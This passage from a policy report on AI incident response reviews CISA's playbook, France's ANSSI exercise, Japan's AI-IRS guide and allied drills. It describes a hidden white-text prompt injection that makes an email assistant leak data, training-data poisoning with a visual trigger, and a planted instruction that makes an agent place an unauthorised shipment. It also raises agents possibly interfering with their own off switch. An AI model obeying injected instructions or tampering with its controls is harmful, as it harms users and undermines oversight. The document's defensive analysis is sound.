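To reassure companies, CISA points them to the 2015 information-sharing law. The law covers cyber threat indicators, which describe or identify a threat or a weakness, and defensive measures, which detect, prevent or reduce one. It has no special category for AI, and CISA says AI-related information is covered only to the extent that it fits one of these two.

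In the MathGPT case, the malicious prompts would qualify as indicators because they show a method of exploiting a vulnerability. A description of the stolen key would also qualify, because it describes the harm. The filter that blocked such prompts would be a defensive measure. A month of other users' conversations with the app would probably be neither an indicator nor a defensive measure. DHS and DOJ say that the law may not cover the entire contents of a hacked computer's hard drive, or network logs sent in bulk, although it does cover indicators extracted from them. The same reasoning should apply to chat logs.

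The checklist therefore asks for some information that the protection may not cover. CISA asks for a model's architecture, its stage of development and any known information about its developer. Those facts are indicators only if a reader needs them to understand the threat, which isn't always the case. A careful lawyer would want to review each answer before it was sent, which is slow work during an attack.

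The sender must also be sharing for a cybersecurity purpose, and must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. A sender that knowingly leaves such information in loses all the law's protections. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so an AI company has more to remove than most. It may use software to remove the information, and is responsible only for what it actually knows when it shares.

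A company's legal protection also depends on how it sends the information. The strongest protection is in the U.S. Code, which requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company "for the sharing or receipt" of indicators or defensive measures in accordance with the law. This protection does not apply to every recipient.

| Recipient and channel | Does the company get the shield against lawsuits? |
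|---|---|
| CISA, by email, web form or automated feed | Yes |
| The company's own federal regulator, about a cybersecurity threat | Yes |
| The FBI or another agency, to follow up an indicator that CISA already has | Yes |
| The FBI or another agency, as the first contact | No, but the other protections apply |
| Another company, or an industry's information-sharing centre | Yes |
| A foreign government | No, and the other protections do not apply either |

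DHS and DOJ play down the fourth row, saying that reporting a crime to the police generally raises no liability problem. The last row is more awkward because British and Australian agencies helped with the playbook. An American developer that shares information directly with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gets none of the 2015 law's protections. It would do better to send the information to CISA and let CISA pass it on.

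The information a company shares is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and sharing it does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege. Companies can exchange warnings with each other without breaking competition law. Government agencies may not use what a company shares to regulate its lawful activities or bring an enforcement action, though they may use it when they write cybersecurity rules. The U.S. Code authorises the sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so companies may share information even when a privacy statute would normally forbid it.

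The 2015 law protects any company that follows its rules, so a small AI firm that has never dealt with the JCDC can email CISA with the same protections as Microsoft. The law firm Alston & Bird described these protections too narrowly when it told its readers that companies get them "through participation as a JCDC partner".

The bigger limitation is that the shield covers only the act of sharing. If a thief takes customers' data from an AI company, the company can tell CISA how it happened without being liable for telling it. But the customers can still sue over the theft, and a regulator that learns of the breach from a newspaper can still investigate, which are surely larger worries for most companies. Congress had also set the law to expire at the end of September 2025, and it lapsed for a time that autumn.

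### Life, health and property out of scope

In the fact sheet, CISA excludes AI safety, fairness and ethics from the playbook's scope. By safety it means matters such as danger to people's lives and health, to property or to the environment. CISA says anyone facing such a danger should deal with it in a timely and appropriate way under their own procedures.

Drawing a line somewhere near here is defensible. CISA specializes in computer security, and its analysts have no particular skill at judging whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous. Companies might also share less if reporting a stolen password could lead to a dispute over whether their product was safe to sell.

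A single event can fall partly inside the playbook's scope and partly outside it. Suppose an attacker poisons the training data of a model that controls chemical dosing at a waterworks. The tampering is an AI cybersecurity incident because it damages the integrity of an AI system, but the danger to the people drinking the water is a safety topic. The waterworks could use the checklist to report the tampering to CISA. The checklist has a line for effects on critical infrastructure, but its examples of harm are financial and reputational, and the playbook leaves the question of who warns the town to the waterworks' own procedures. If the same model got the dose wrong because of a fault in its training, with no attacker involved, the playbook would not cover the event at all.

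Referring companies to their own procedures also helps only if they have good ones. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that AI companies' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating risks. It found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control, in which human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous system, should trigger an emergency response. A company that follows the playbook during a loss of control may therefore have no plan of its own to use.

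In slides from 2026, NIST proposed dividing its own work on AI incidents in much the same way, with one project for attacks on AI and another for misuse and malfunction. Unlike the playbook, NIST planned to cover both.

### A sharing guide without a response plan

The Frontier Model Forum separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in which everyone gives and receives. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering. By these definitions, CISA's playbook is almost entirely about sharing. It sets no deadline for notifying anyone. Its checklist grades harm on four levels, from "negligible" to "severe", but the procedure is the same for all of them. It also gives companies no instructions for containing an attack.

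The playbook lacks guidance on the response steps described in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that still listed playbooks for AI incidents as work to be done eighteen months later. An AI provider might have to cut off customers' access, isolate the servers that run the model, stop all further training, return to an earlier copy known to be safe, or remove some of an agent's abilities. A customer could instead disconnect the model from its own systems and call the provider. Each step has drawbacks. Returning to an earlier copy, for example, may break products that depend on the newer one, and somebody has to decide whether a suspicion of poisoning justifies that. CISA's checklist has a place to record that a company rolled back its model, but the playbook has no advice on when to do it.

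The best defence of CISA's decision to leave deadlines out of the playbook is that the agency has no general power to give orders to private companies, so any deadline would have been only a request. Congress had also told CISA in a 2022 law to write compulsory reporting rules for critical infrastructure, and deadlines belonged more naturally there.

Another argument in the playbook's defence is that it rests on trust. Officials and executives told Axios that it came from three and a half years of learning to share confidential information with one another. Eric Wenger of Cisco said the exercises had let companies meet officials, "look them in the eye" and judge whether they would use the information as agreed. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear that it will lead to penalties or lawsuits, or help their competitors. The Forum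 has an interest in this argument because its members would have to obey stricter rules, but Cyber Storm players and Lucas pointed to a similar reluctance to share information.

A strict deadline can also make reports worse. A company that must explain an incident within three days will do so before it knows the cause, and the forum warns that such reports tend to be premature and unreliable. CISA's checklist, by contrast, accepts unconfirmed suspicions and lets the sender mark them as unconfirmed. A developer can send half a page about a strange file on the first morning, before deciding whether it amounts to an incident.

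These points justify the missing deadlines fairly well, but they justify the missing containment steps much less. CISA needs no legal power to offer advice, and advice on when to withdraw a model would not have discouraged anyone from sharing information. A better justification is that the details vary between systems and go out of date, which is why NIST also leaves them to each organisation. But companies with different architectures can still use the same general procedures. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, includes a library of sample playbooks and a chart that assigns responsibilities within a security team. CISA could have published something similar, marked it voluntary and promised to revise it.

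Sam Kinch, who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security and US Cyber Command before joining the security vendor Tanium, liked the checklist and the emphasis on working together. But in CyberScoop's *CISA’s AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration, but trust is key*, he wrote that the department had often taken weeks or months to pass information from companies and local governments to the FBI and Cyber Command. After a delay that long, a warning about the malicious PyTorch package would have been of little use by February. Kinch gives no examples or figures, and the law's automatic relay is supposed to prevent such delays for indicators. If he is right, a reporting deadline for companies would have targeted the wrong part of the process.

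The playbook also did not settle where AI developers should share information. In June 2026, *AI Integrity* (2026) still recommended a new centre where the developers of the most advanced models and the operators of their data centres could exchange incident reports and intelligence with the government.

Most of the public praise came from companies that had helped write the playbook. Cisco said the second exercise had made it practical and actionable. In CISA's press release, Diana Kelley of Protect AI called it "an essential tool", and Cisco's Omar Santos praised it under its old title. CISA promised regular updates, but it was already uncertain on the day of publication whether the agency could make them. Axios reported that Republican leaders in the Senate had called for CISA's abolition, and Easterly and other senior officials were due to leave the following Monday. Alex Levinson, Scale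 AI's head of security, said his company would keep sharing information with its JCDC partners even if the new administration dismantled the programme.

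## France's exercise at the February 2025 AI summit

On 11 February 2025, four weeks after CISA published its playbook, France's national cybersecurity agency, the Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information (ANSSI), ran an exercise alongside the AI Action Summit, which France was hosting that week. About 250 people spent the afternoon at Campus Cyber, a building shared by security firms and government agencies in Paris's La Défense business district. They talked through a fictional attack that begins inside an AI supplier and ends with the evacuation of an airport.

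ANSSI's attendance figures for the exercise differ. Its press release the following day, *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), gives nearly 250 participants, while its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) gives nearly 200. The difference is probably whether facilitators and observers are counted, since ANSSI's lessons report of September 2025, *AI & Cyber* (2025), lists 50 of them separately from more than 200 professionals. Even the lower figure exceeds the roughly 150 specialists CISA counted across its two exercises.

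The participants held 20 nationalities and came from more than 70 companies, including technology giants and start-ups, and officials from foreign institutions also attended. ANSSI describes the players as manufacturers, designers of AI systems, and specialists in cybersecurity and crisis management. Unlike CISA, which had named thirteen of the participating companies in its case, ANSSI did not publish a list of companies or countries, so outsiders can't tell which AI developers took part or whether any participants worked for an airport or a bank.

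ANSSI held the exercise because it thought that AI and cybersecurity experts were not working together enough. The exercise aimed to spread good practice for dealing with attacks on AI systems, get the two groups talking about the protective measures such systems need, and explore what people should share after a serious incident. Vincent Strubel, the agency's director general, wanted this conversation to happen away from "merchants of fear and merchants of dreams".

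### How the afternoon ran

ANSSI spread the players across several crisis rooms, each with a mix of professions and types of organisation. Two facilitators ran each room, one a specialist in crisis management and the other in AI security. The players began by introducing themselves and saying whether they were cyber experts or AI experts. In many companies these two groups work in separate departments, and a security manager who orders staff to "isolate the model" may never have asked a data scientist which machines that involves.

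ANSSI chose the consultancy Wavestone as one of the few organisations to help create the simulation (Wavestone, 2025). The scenario drew on ANSSI's risk analysis, *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), which the German and Canadian cyber agencies and 17 other foreign partners had co-signed.

At 2:10 pm the players watched a fictional television bulletin about the summit, which the newsreader interrupted to report a security flaw in a popular AI assistant. Discussion of the first inject began at 2:40, and a new inject followed every five to fifteen minutes until 4:40. The story covers six days, so the tables had roughly twenty minutes for each fictional day, compared with less than four for the players at Reston.

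### A thief in the mailbox

ANSSI's *Situation Information file & guiding questions*, the facilitators' script, contains the first strand. A fictional supplier, NeuralForge, publishes an open-source office assistant called Alfred, which summarises mail, searches documents and can send emails on the user's behalf. On the first morning, a researcher reveals that a prompt injection can make Alfred leak data. That afternoon, NovaTrade Capital, a trading company, realises that its own copy has the flaw. On the second day, the French, German and American cyber agencies issue an alert and warn Alfred's users to expect phishing.

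The alert comes too late for NovaTrade. That evening, an anonymous social media user tags NovaTrade and several other companies and admits to using the flaw to access their data. NovaTrade's security team confirms the attack but cannot determine how much data was taken. On Day 3, employees receive a blackmail email. On Day 4, a journalist calls about NovaTrade documents on the dark web, some of them marked "CONFIDENTIAL".

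The thief had hidden an instruction in white text in an email to Alfred's users, and Alfred followed it. ANSSI's facilitator slides, *AI & Cyber* (2025), which have the same title as the lessons report, explain that the thief wanted business data in NovaTrade's conventional systems and used the assistant only to reach it.

### An airport evacuates

On Day 5 the press notices that Northgate International Airport is also a NeuralForge customer. The airport correctly denies using Alfred. It uses a different NeuralForge product, a proprietary model that monitors security camera footage for crowd movements, abandoned parcels, suspicious behaviour and armed people. The airport boasts that the system can also spot risks in advance, and has authorised it to order an evacuation based on its own analysis.

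On Day 6, the surveillance team reports more false alarms than it can handle. The system then wrongly detects armed people on the airport's perimeter and automatically triggers an evacuation. A journalist's video of the scene goes viral. The airport's security staff review the footage and find that several people waved strange symbols at the cameras shortly before the evacuation.

The players learned the cause only in the last inject. Before the scenario began, an attacker, supposedly working for a state, had broken into NeuralForge's office network, moved from there to its AI systems and poisoned the training data. The poisoned model worked normally until a particular symbol appeared in an image. The attacker then hired people to hold the symbol up to cameras in the airport.

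NeuralForge traces Alfred's flaw to the same poisoned dataset, which had trained Alfred to respond to a certain sequence of text. Somebody had therefore planted what looked like an ordinary prompt-injection weakness. ANSSI does not explain how the blackmailers learned the sequence, though they may have found it in the researcher's publication.

ANSSI did not consider the airport attack likely. Its press release says that conventional attacks remain the most credible threat to AI systems. In a similar example, someone poisons a warehouse's surveillance model so that it ignores intruders in clothes of a certain colour, which the agency calls particularly complex to carry out. A year later, *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), by ANSSI's incident response centre, CERT-FR, reported that the agency still knew of no case in which an attacker had tampered with training data.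 That finding covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code, so it does not rule out attacks on surveillance models.

CERT-FR also cites an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, according to which 250 malicious documents could be enough to poison a generative model, however much training data it has. If so, the hard part of such an attack is probably getting the documents into the training data and making the trigger work at a useful moment. ANSSI gave the common attack eighty minutes and the rare one about an hour, which seems sensible for people who had come to learn about both.

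### The eleven questions

Every inject from 2:40 onwards except the evacuation came with what ANSSI calls a guiding question, and most of these contain two or three questions.

| Time | Point in the story | What the facilitators asked |
|---|---|---|
| 2:40 | The researcher reveals Alfred's flaw | How can AI suppliers and customers share information about vulnerabilities better? |
| 2:50 | NovaTrade finds that it has the flaw | What would alert you to an attack, and how would you spread the word internally? |
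| 3:00 | Three governments issue an alert | How do you choose a model or supplier and judge its security? |
| 3:10 | The thief goes public | How does your monitoring adapt, how do you trace a past attack, and which data could the AI system reach? |
| 3:25 | Blackmail emails arrive | What would you do first? |
| 3:35 | NeuralForge starts an investigation | How would you assess the effect on your most important customers, and the risks of specialised models? |
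| 3:50 | Stolen documents appear online | What crisis strategy would you use, and is it specific to AI? |
| 4:00 | The airport defends its cameras | How do you balance AI in security tools against privacy, bias and dependence on automation? |
| 4:15 | False alarms multiply | How does your monitoring adapt, and how do you respond to anomalies during a crisis? |
| 4:30 | Staff find the symbols on film | How would you isolate the system, and manage the risks from outside suppliers? |
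| 4:40 | NeuralForge finds the poisoned data | How would you protect the training of models in future? |

The answers are in the second annex to the lessons report, ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*. ANSSI merged the discussions from all the rooms, so the annex does not attribute views to any person, company or table. It also contains no vote counts, so readers have to judge the strength of agreement from ANSSI's wording, such as "widely shared" for one answer and "unanimously" for another. ANSSI also states in the report that the recommendations bind neither the participants nor the organisers.

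### What the players agreed on

The players' most common answer was to disconnect a compromised system from the internet in the first minutes of an incident but leave its power on. Disconnecting the system stops further theft, and keeping it running preserves evidence in its working memory that would be lost in a shutdown. A company that rents its model does not have the machine, so it could not take these steps itself.

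The players also wanted to isolate parts of an AI system more precisely than security teams usually do. An AI system consists of models, several sets of data, and the interfaces that connect them to other software, and a team may need to seal off each part separately. NovaTrade might stop Alfred from sending email while leaving document search running. The airport might keep the camera alerts but require a guard to confirm them before anyone evacuates. The players supported "controlled downgrading" of critical systems so that essential work could continue. ANSSI adds in the lessons report that continuity plans should include manual procedures to replace the AI.

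To detect attacks, the players wanted to map all of the system's parts first, then monitor the data flowing through them, what the model has permission to read, and how its answers change over time. A drop in performance or an unexpected bias may be a sign of tampering. The airport's rising number of false alarms was such a sign, but its staff would have had to treat a nuisance as a possible attack. NovaTrade had less evidence and found proof of the theft only after the thief had announced it.

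To reconstruct an attack, investigators would need logs of the model's inputs, its outputs and the steps in between. The players doubted that traditional forensic methods would be enough for such opaque systems. ANSSI suggests recording a model's "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. That could help with Alfred if the log showed the assistant treating a line in an email as an instruction. But written reasoning does not always accurately explain why a model did something, and ordinary video-surveillance models do not produce any.

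Recovery was harder because retraining a poisoned model is expensive, and the new version may undo adjustments that customers have made to their own copies. Instead of retraining, the players proposed stronger filters around the model, a temporary replacement, or small targeted changes to its weights.

A filter that blocks the trigger works only if somebody knows the trigger, which the players noted is hard to find. A replacement helps only if its maker did not use the same poisoned data. ANSSI concludes in the press release that organisations should design their systems to survive a long period without the AI component, or a period in which nobody knows whether it can be trusted. This is probably the project's most useful advice, and an organisation can act on it before anything goes wrong.

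The players wanted suppliers to set up secure channels for reporting vulnerabilities and to tell each important customer how a flaw affected its systems, what to do immediately and when to expect a permanent fix. They also wanted customers to audit their suppliers, put security clauses in contracts and prepare a way to replace a supplier that an attacker had compromised. Several answers recommend an inventory of everything that went into an AI product, including its pre-trained models and software libraries. The airport's denial shows the need for one, because the airport correctly checked whether it used Alfred but needed to know what its own product had in common with Alfred.

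According to ANSSI, the players agreed unanimously only on the final question, where they supported familiar measures: regular staff training, security audits, penetration tests and attention to security from the design stage. They also mentioned newer techniques, such as training on data that stays in several separate places or computing on encrypted data, but ANSSI says they emphasized good practice more than breakthroughs.

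The players complained that AI and cybersecurity researchers keep to their own circles, which slows the spread of warnings. They also wanted public alerts that data scientists could understand. They said much less about what a company should tell the government beyond the notifications required by law.

French law already removes one obstacle to reporting to ANSSI. Officials must normally pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors, but a person who reports a vulnerability in good faith, and only to ANSSI, can have their identity protected. ANSSI received 235 such reports in 2025, nearly two thirds of them about websites. Lucas would have less reason to worry about speaking in front of the US Justice Department under a similar rule, although the French rule protects individuals who find flaws and gives no general protection to companies that have been attacked.

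### What they left unsettled

ANSSI's summary of the players' views gives two conflicting answers to whether an attack on an AI system needs a special crisis strategy. It first calls for a significant redesign of existing strategies and a "fundamentally new" approach, because AI systems are opaque and can learn. A few paragraphs later, it concludes that crisis management does not need to be rethought in depth, only extended to cover the peculiarities of AI. It also describes AI as a true change of paradigm but not a "game changer". Perhaps players in different rooms disagreed and ANSSI printed both views, or an editor at the agency toned down an alarming draft without removing all of it.

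The other ten answers mostly support the second view. The players found that ordinary steps, such as disconnecting the machine, preserving evidence, restricting access and telling customers, needed adapting more than replacing. Lucas had reached much the same conclusion after the American exercise. The clearest exception is repairing a model, for which the players had no standard method to adapt.

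Diagnosis is another exception. The players repeatedly said that a response team must work out whether an AI system has been attacked or has malfunctioned, and that this is often harder than with other software, but they did not say how to do it. The surge of false alarms at the airport could have come from new lighting or a faulty update as easily as from an attacker. If the team guesses wrong, it may spend days looking for an intruder when there is none, or retrain a model while an intruder is still inside the network.

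To save time, the players were also willing to let software isolate affected systems or run repairs by itself. But they wanted a human in control of critical functions, including security, and ANSSI's lessons report recommends limits on automatic decisions in critical settings. These positions can conflict. If the airport had let software disconnect any camera system that behaved strangely, the people with the symbols could have used that software to switch off the surveillance.

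The players also did not settle where the supplier's responsibility ends and the customer's begins. They agreed that both have some, and ANSSI lists the division among the eight main issues from the day. The problem is worse with open-source models. Customers can inspect the code, but so can attackers, who may exploit flaws sooner. The players found no standard security criteria for comparing models, so even careful buyers have little basis for choosing between them. During 2025, ANSSI worked on methods for evaluating and certifying AI systems, which would help if buyers came to rely on them.

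### Beside the American exercises

In the published American scenario, the damage is to software and data. ANSSI's scenario ends with crowds leaving an airport, so it combines a security incident with the kind of danger to people that CISA's playbook leaves to each organisation's own procedures. The French scenario also includes a machine authorised to act autonomously, although a human attacker still causes the failure, as in the Reston exercise.

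ANSSI made surprisingly little use of this in the discussion. The facilitators attached no question to the evacuation inject. Five minutes later they asked how to isolate the computer system, with prompts mostly about choosing outside software libraries and securing the training environment. Participants did not have to decide who could countermand an evacuation order, or how the airport would spot a real gunman with its surveillance model switched off. A facilitator who reuses the scenario could easily add both questions.

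The supplier plays a much larger part in the French scenario. One break-in at NeuralForge harms customers in two industries, and the sixth question has players consider a flaw from the supplier's side. But NeuralForge is an ideal supplier. It starts investigating immediately and finds the poisoned data behind both attacks within three days, although ANSSI's press release warned that root causes in AI are especially hard to find. A slower or less honest company would have tested the players more. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes later exercises with European policymakers in which the government had publicly funded the developer of the dangerous model, so acting against the company meant admitting its own mistake.

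ANSSI was far more open about the results than CISA, which has released only the scenario from its first exercise. ANSSI published a complete kit in English, with the facilitators' briefing, the scenario, the questions, a player's guide and the script, followed by the lessons report and the participants' answers. Any organisation can run the exercise and, if someone there reads French, compare its answers with those given in Paris. The script's timeline for Day 6 mistakenly puts the surge in false alarms at 4:30 pm, after the evacuation it is supposed to precede.

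The French documents contain proposals but very little about how the players performed. They do not record how long each group took to agree on disconnecting a system, which facts the players missed, or whether anyone suspected the training data before the last inject. CISA's report on Cyber Storm IX was better in this respect because it described what players had misunderstood. The American exercises also fed into a checklist and an address for submitting it, while the French one produced recommendations, most of them for companies. An AI supplier could learn a good deal from these recommendations about what its customers expect from it in a crisis, but not much about what information ANSSI would want.

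## Japan's response guide and exercises in other allied countries

The players in Paris had no method for telling an attack on an AI system from a malfunction. Eleven months later, on 9 January 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute, a public body founded in February 2024, published the *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), which partly addresses this problem. The institute wants organisations to build AI systems so that staff can see why a system acted and can stop one faulty part while the rest keeps working. Although AI-IRS stands for AI Incident Response System, it is a conceptual framework, and the institute left detailed procedures for later documents.

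### Incidents without an attacker

The institute defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's behaviour departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards by more than an organisation or society will tolerate. This is much broader than CISA's definition because it requires neither an attacker nor a lack of lawful authority. An assistant that deletes its owner's customer database by mistake would count if the damage were serious enough, and so would a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

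This definition is vague. During an incident, an analyst can check whether someone copied a file without permission, but she can't look up society's tolerance for risk. A company that adopted the definition would have to write its own thresholds first.

The institute also expects staff to often log an AI incident as an ordinary cyber incident and discover only later that the AI was the cause. If so, the regular security team will usually respond first, and it needs to know enough about AI to suspect the model.

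### What the institute thinks existing frameworks miss

The institute builds on NIST's incident response guide. It wrongly attributes the four phases of the 2012 version to the 2025 revision, but the error matters little because the institute's argument concerns only detection and containment, which both versions include.

Detection normally relies on logs and alerts. A conventional system's parts are fairly stable, so its designers can decide in advance which events to record and what counts as abnormal. An AI system may use different documents, tools and outside services for each request, and may answer the same question differently the next time. A record of questions and answers will then show that something went wrong, but not whether the cause was an outside service, contaminated data or something the model made up. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the fault.

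Containment normally means isolating a device, a server, a network or an account. When bad behaviour comes from the interaction between a model, its data and an outside service, it is hard to know which to isolate. A team that isolates too little leaves the problem running, but the institute is more worried about teams that cannot find the cause and shut down everything.

Both difficulties are worse with AI agents, which plan, call tools and update their stored memory over long tasks, so an early mistake may not do visible damage until much later. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Release of the AI Incident Response Approach Book* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the guide, gives the spread of agents as a particular reason why conventional incident response is becoming inadequate.

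The institute overstates part of this case. The weights of a commercial language model usually stay the same until the supplier releases a new version, whereas the institute writes that AI updates itself during operation. The practical problem remains, because the documents, tools and memory around the model do change. Ordinary cloud software also depends on many outside services, and the institute borrows the technique engineers already use to trace requests through them.

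Tracing can show that an agent received a particular document, but not why it acted on a sentence in it, which is harder to determine. The institute recommends recording the system's reasoning as well, but the written reasoning may not be the real cause of the behavior. ANSSI's suggestion to log a model's chain of thought has the same weakness.

### Two criteria and a midnight shipment

The institute judges an organisation's readiness by two criteria. Observability is how well staff can monitor, in real time, the basis for an AI system's decisions, its internal state and the data flowing through it. Controllability is how well they can limit the effects of its autonomous behaviour. Observability corresponds to the detection and analysis phase of incident response, and controllability to containment and recovery.

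One of the institute's examples involves three fictional companies. Company A develops a model, Company B provides a service based on it, and Company C uses the service as an agent that plans production and orders shipments. One of the outside reports the agent reads contains a planted instruction, and in the middle of the night the agent orders a shipment that nobody at Company C has authorised.

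The institute describes the worst and best outcomes. The two middle rows of the table extend its example to the other combinations of the criteria.

| State | Observable? | Controllable? | What happens at Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanaged | No | No | The goods leave before anyone notices. Company A says its model is normal, Company B reports an unexpected command, and nobody finds the cause |
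| Limited observation | No | Yes | Staff can stop the agent but can't find the fault, so they halt all planning and do not know when to restart |
| Limited control | Yes | No | Staff see the planted instruction and the order, but have no way to cancel it and have to ring the loading dock |
| Ideal | Yes | Yes | Software finds the instruction in the agent's logs and blocks the order, while other work continues |

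To reach the ideal state, the institute recommends that staff be able to switch off each outside connection, module and change to the agent's memory separately. It also recommends an isolated control interface, with higher privileges than the AI system, that keeps working when the system misbehaves. This may be the guide's most valuable suggestion, because an agent with broad access to a company's computers might otherwise be able to interfere with its own off switch.

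The criteria are imprecise because the institute gives no scale for either. A company that needs an hour to stop its agent and one that needs five seconds could both call their agents controllable, though only the faster company would have kept its goods in the case of the midnight shipment.

Company C's investigation stalls because no single company holds the full record. The institute therefore supports a "software bill of materials" for AI, an inventory of the models, datasets and other components in a product. The French players had asked for much the same thing, and the G7 countries' cybersecurity working group has published a shared vision for these inventories. The institute accepts that an inventory does not show how a system behaves while it is running, so Company C could use one to identify the model it had rented but not to find out what the agent did that night.

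The institute also considers who is legally bound by an agent's unexpected actions, using a model law on automated contracts from the United Nations' trade law commission. If Company C's agent had agreed a sale, the agreement would normally count as Company C's own under the model law. But the buyer could not rely on the agreement if Company C had no reason to expect the sale and the buyer knew, or should have known, that Company C did not expect it. The institute worries that this protection could disappear in practice, because AI is widely known to be unpredictable and a court might decide that Company C should have expected almost anything. Better records would help Company C show what it could reasonably have foreseen.

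### An AI to judge the incident

The institute doubts that people can keep up with AI incidents by hand, and proposes "AI as an Incident Judge", a second AI that searches a record of the system's components and history when something abnormal happens. It infers which part is responsible and chooses the smallest action that would contain the problem. Other software then carries out the action using measures registered in advance. The result goes into the record so that the response is faster next time.

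In another of the institute's examples, a company's AI makes bad business decisions because someone mislabelled part of its training data. The judge traces the fault to that data, and the system isolates the affected parts and returns the model to a safe state before any human intervenes.

The best argument for this design is its speed, because an agent can place an order in seconds. The registered list also limits what the judge can do. But to investigate the midnight shipment, the judge would have to read the planted instruction that had fooled the agent, and it might be fooled too. It could also shut down a healthy system after a false alarm, and the guide does not explain who could overrule the judge. The players in Paris had the same difficulty when they asked for both automatic isolation and human control of critical functions.

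The successful outcomes in the institute's three examples are also illustrations, not test results. In each example, AI-IRS works the first time, and management then decides to use more AI.

### Testing the machine and the organisation

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 and listed the Japanese guide among existing resources (NIST, *AI Incident Management*). The institute's chief researcher, Kazuaki Nimura, presented the framework and suggested how to test it. In *AI-IRS*, Nimura (2026) argues that repeating a model's pre-release tests is not enough, because its behaviour also depends on real users, data and tools. He proposes recreating real incidents to see whether the system can detect, analyse, contain and recover from them.

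To get evidence about machines that a tabletop exercise cannot provide, Company C could plant a harmless instruction in a report and time how long its staff or software took to block the resulting order.

Nimura also acknowledges in the slides that organisational readiness is "not specifically described" in the guide. A company could follow the guide closely and still not know who may shut down the agent or which official to call. The main reported benefit of the American exercises, by contrast, was a list of contacts. The Japan AI Safety Institute does propose building an early warning network in future, through which organisations would share vulnerabilities and signs of anomalies. Its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) describes the guide as a catalyst and reference, not a list of best practices.

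Two of the three examples begin with planted text and one with mislabelled data; none begins with an agent acting without instruction. But the criteria do not depend on an attacker. If Company C's agent had ordered the shipment without any planted text, staff would still have needed to see the order and block it. The guide therefore fits uninstructed action better than its examples suggest, at least as long as the agent does not tamper with the logs or switches.

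### Rehearsals of AI as the attacker's tool

In the American and French exercises, AI was the target of the attack. South Korea has a response guide for a similar problem. Digital Policy Alert's *Internet and Security Agency issued AI security threat response manual* (2026) reports that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) published the guide on 7 July 2026 and that it focuses on threats associated with large language models.

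Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, separates incidents in which an AI system is attacked from those in which an attacker uses AI to deceive people, for example by making phishing more convincing. The distinction matters to responders because in the second case the victim may not use AI at all, and the model that needs restricting belongs to someone else.

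Senior officials faced this problem in three tabletop exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND published the findings in July 2026. Its European arm developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played members of a cabinet. In the first round, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government could at least put pressure on the developer.

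The second round removed that option. Another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights that anyone could download and run. Such a model is harder to monitor or add safeguards to, so the officials had to think more about protecting the likely victims.

The officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and RAND reports that they wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so they could not decide which systems to protect first. They had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks. Participants suggested that governments could use public funding and purchasing contracts to get more information from developers. They found specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad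 public warnings.

These findings are better than anything CISA has published from its AI tabletops because they describe what went wrong during the exercise. However, they come from a small number of officials and one scenario.

Twice a year, KISA runs drills in which companies face phishing emails, floods of traffic meant to overwhelm their websites, attempts to break into those websites and searches for weaknesses in their servers. Money Today's *AI agent takes on hacker role* (2026) reported in September that AI agents would play the website intruder for the first time, as a pilot, in drills planned for 19 to 30 October 2026. The agents would study each company's site, devise attacks to suit it and look for vulnerabilities, which human hackers had previously done by hand. Companies of any size or industry could apply. No results from the pilot seem to be public.

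KISA released some results from the first half of the year. Companies that had done the traffic drill before responded more than three times faster on average than newcomers. Practice probably helped, but companies that volunteer repeatedly may also have already had better security teams.

### Europe's largest cyber exercise

The European Union's main exercise series, Cyber Europe, is much larger than any of the AI exercises. The eighth took place on 10 and 11 June 2026 with more than 5,000 participants, according to *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In the scenario, a coordinated attack disrupts port navigation and logistics, causing near-collisions between ships, and halts cross-border trains. Ransomware then paralyses ticketing and exposes passengers' information. The previous exercise concerned energy, according to the Tech Monitor's *ENISA's Cyber Europe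 2024 tests resilience of EU energy sector* (2024).

ENISA's public description of the 2026 scenario does not mention AI, but the exercise tested arrangements that Europe would probably need in a large AI incident. One was the EU's 2025 Cyber Blueprint, which "clarifies roles and responsibilities in a crisis", according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). Another was the Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private incident response firms that ENISA can send to help. Players had to follow the agency's procedure for requesting it. A future scenario could test whether those firms can repair a poisoned model. ENISA promised after-action reports on the exercise.

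### Britain prepares for agents acting alone

No public exercise in Britain or in the European and Korean programmes seems to have involved an AI agent causing the crisis by acting without instruction. Governments may have held classified or unpublished exercises on this scenario, and other allies such as Australia, Canada and Singapore may have rehearsed it too.

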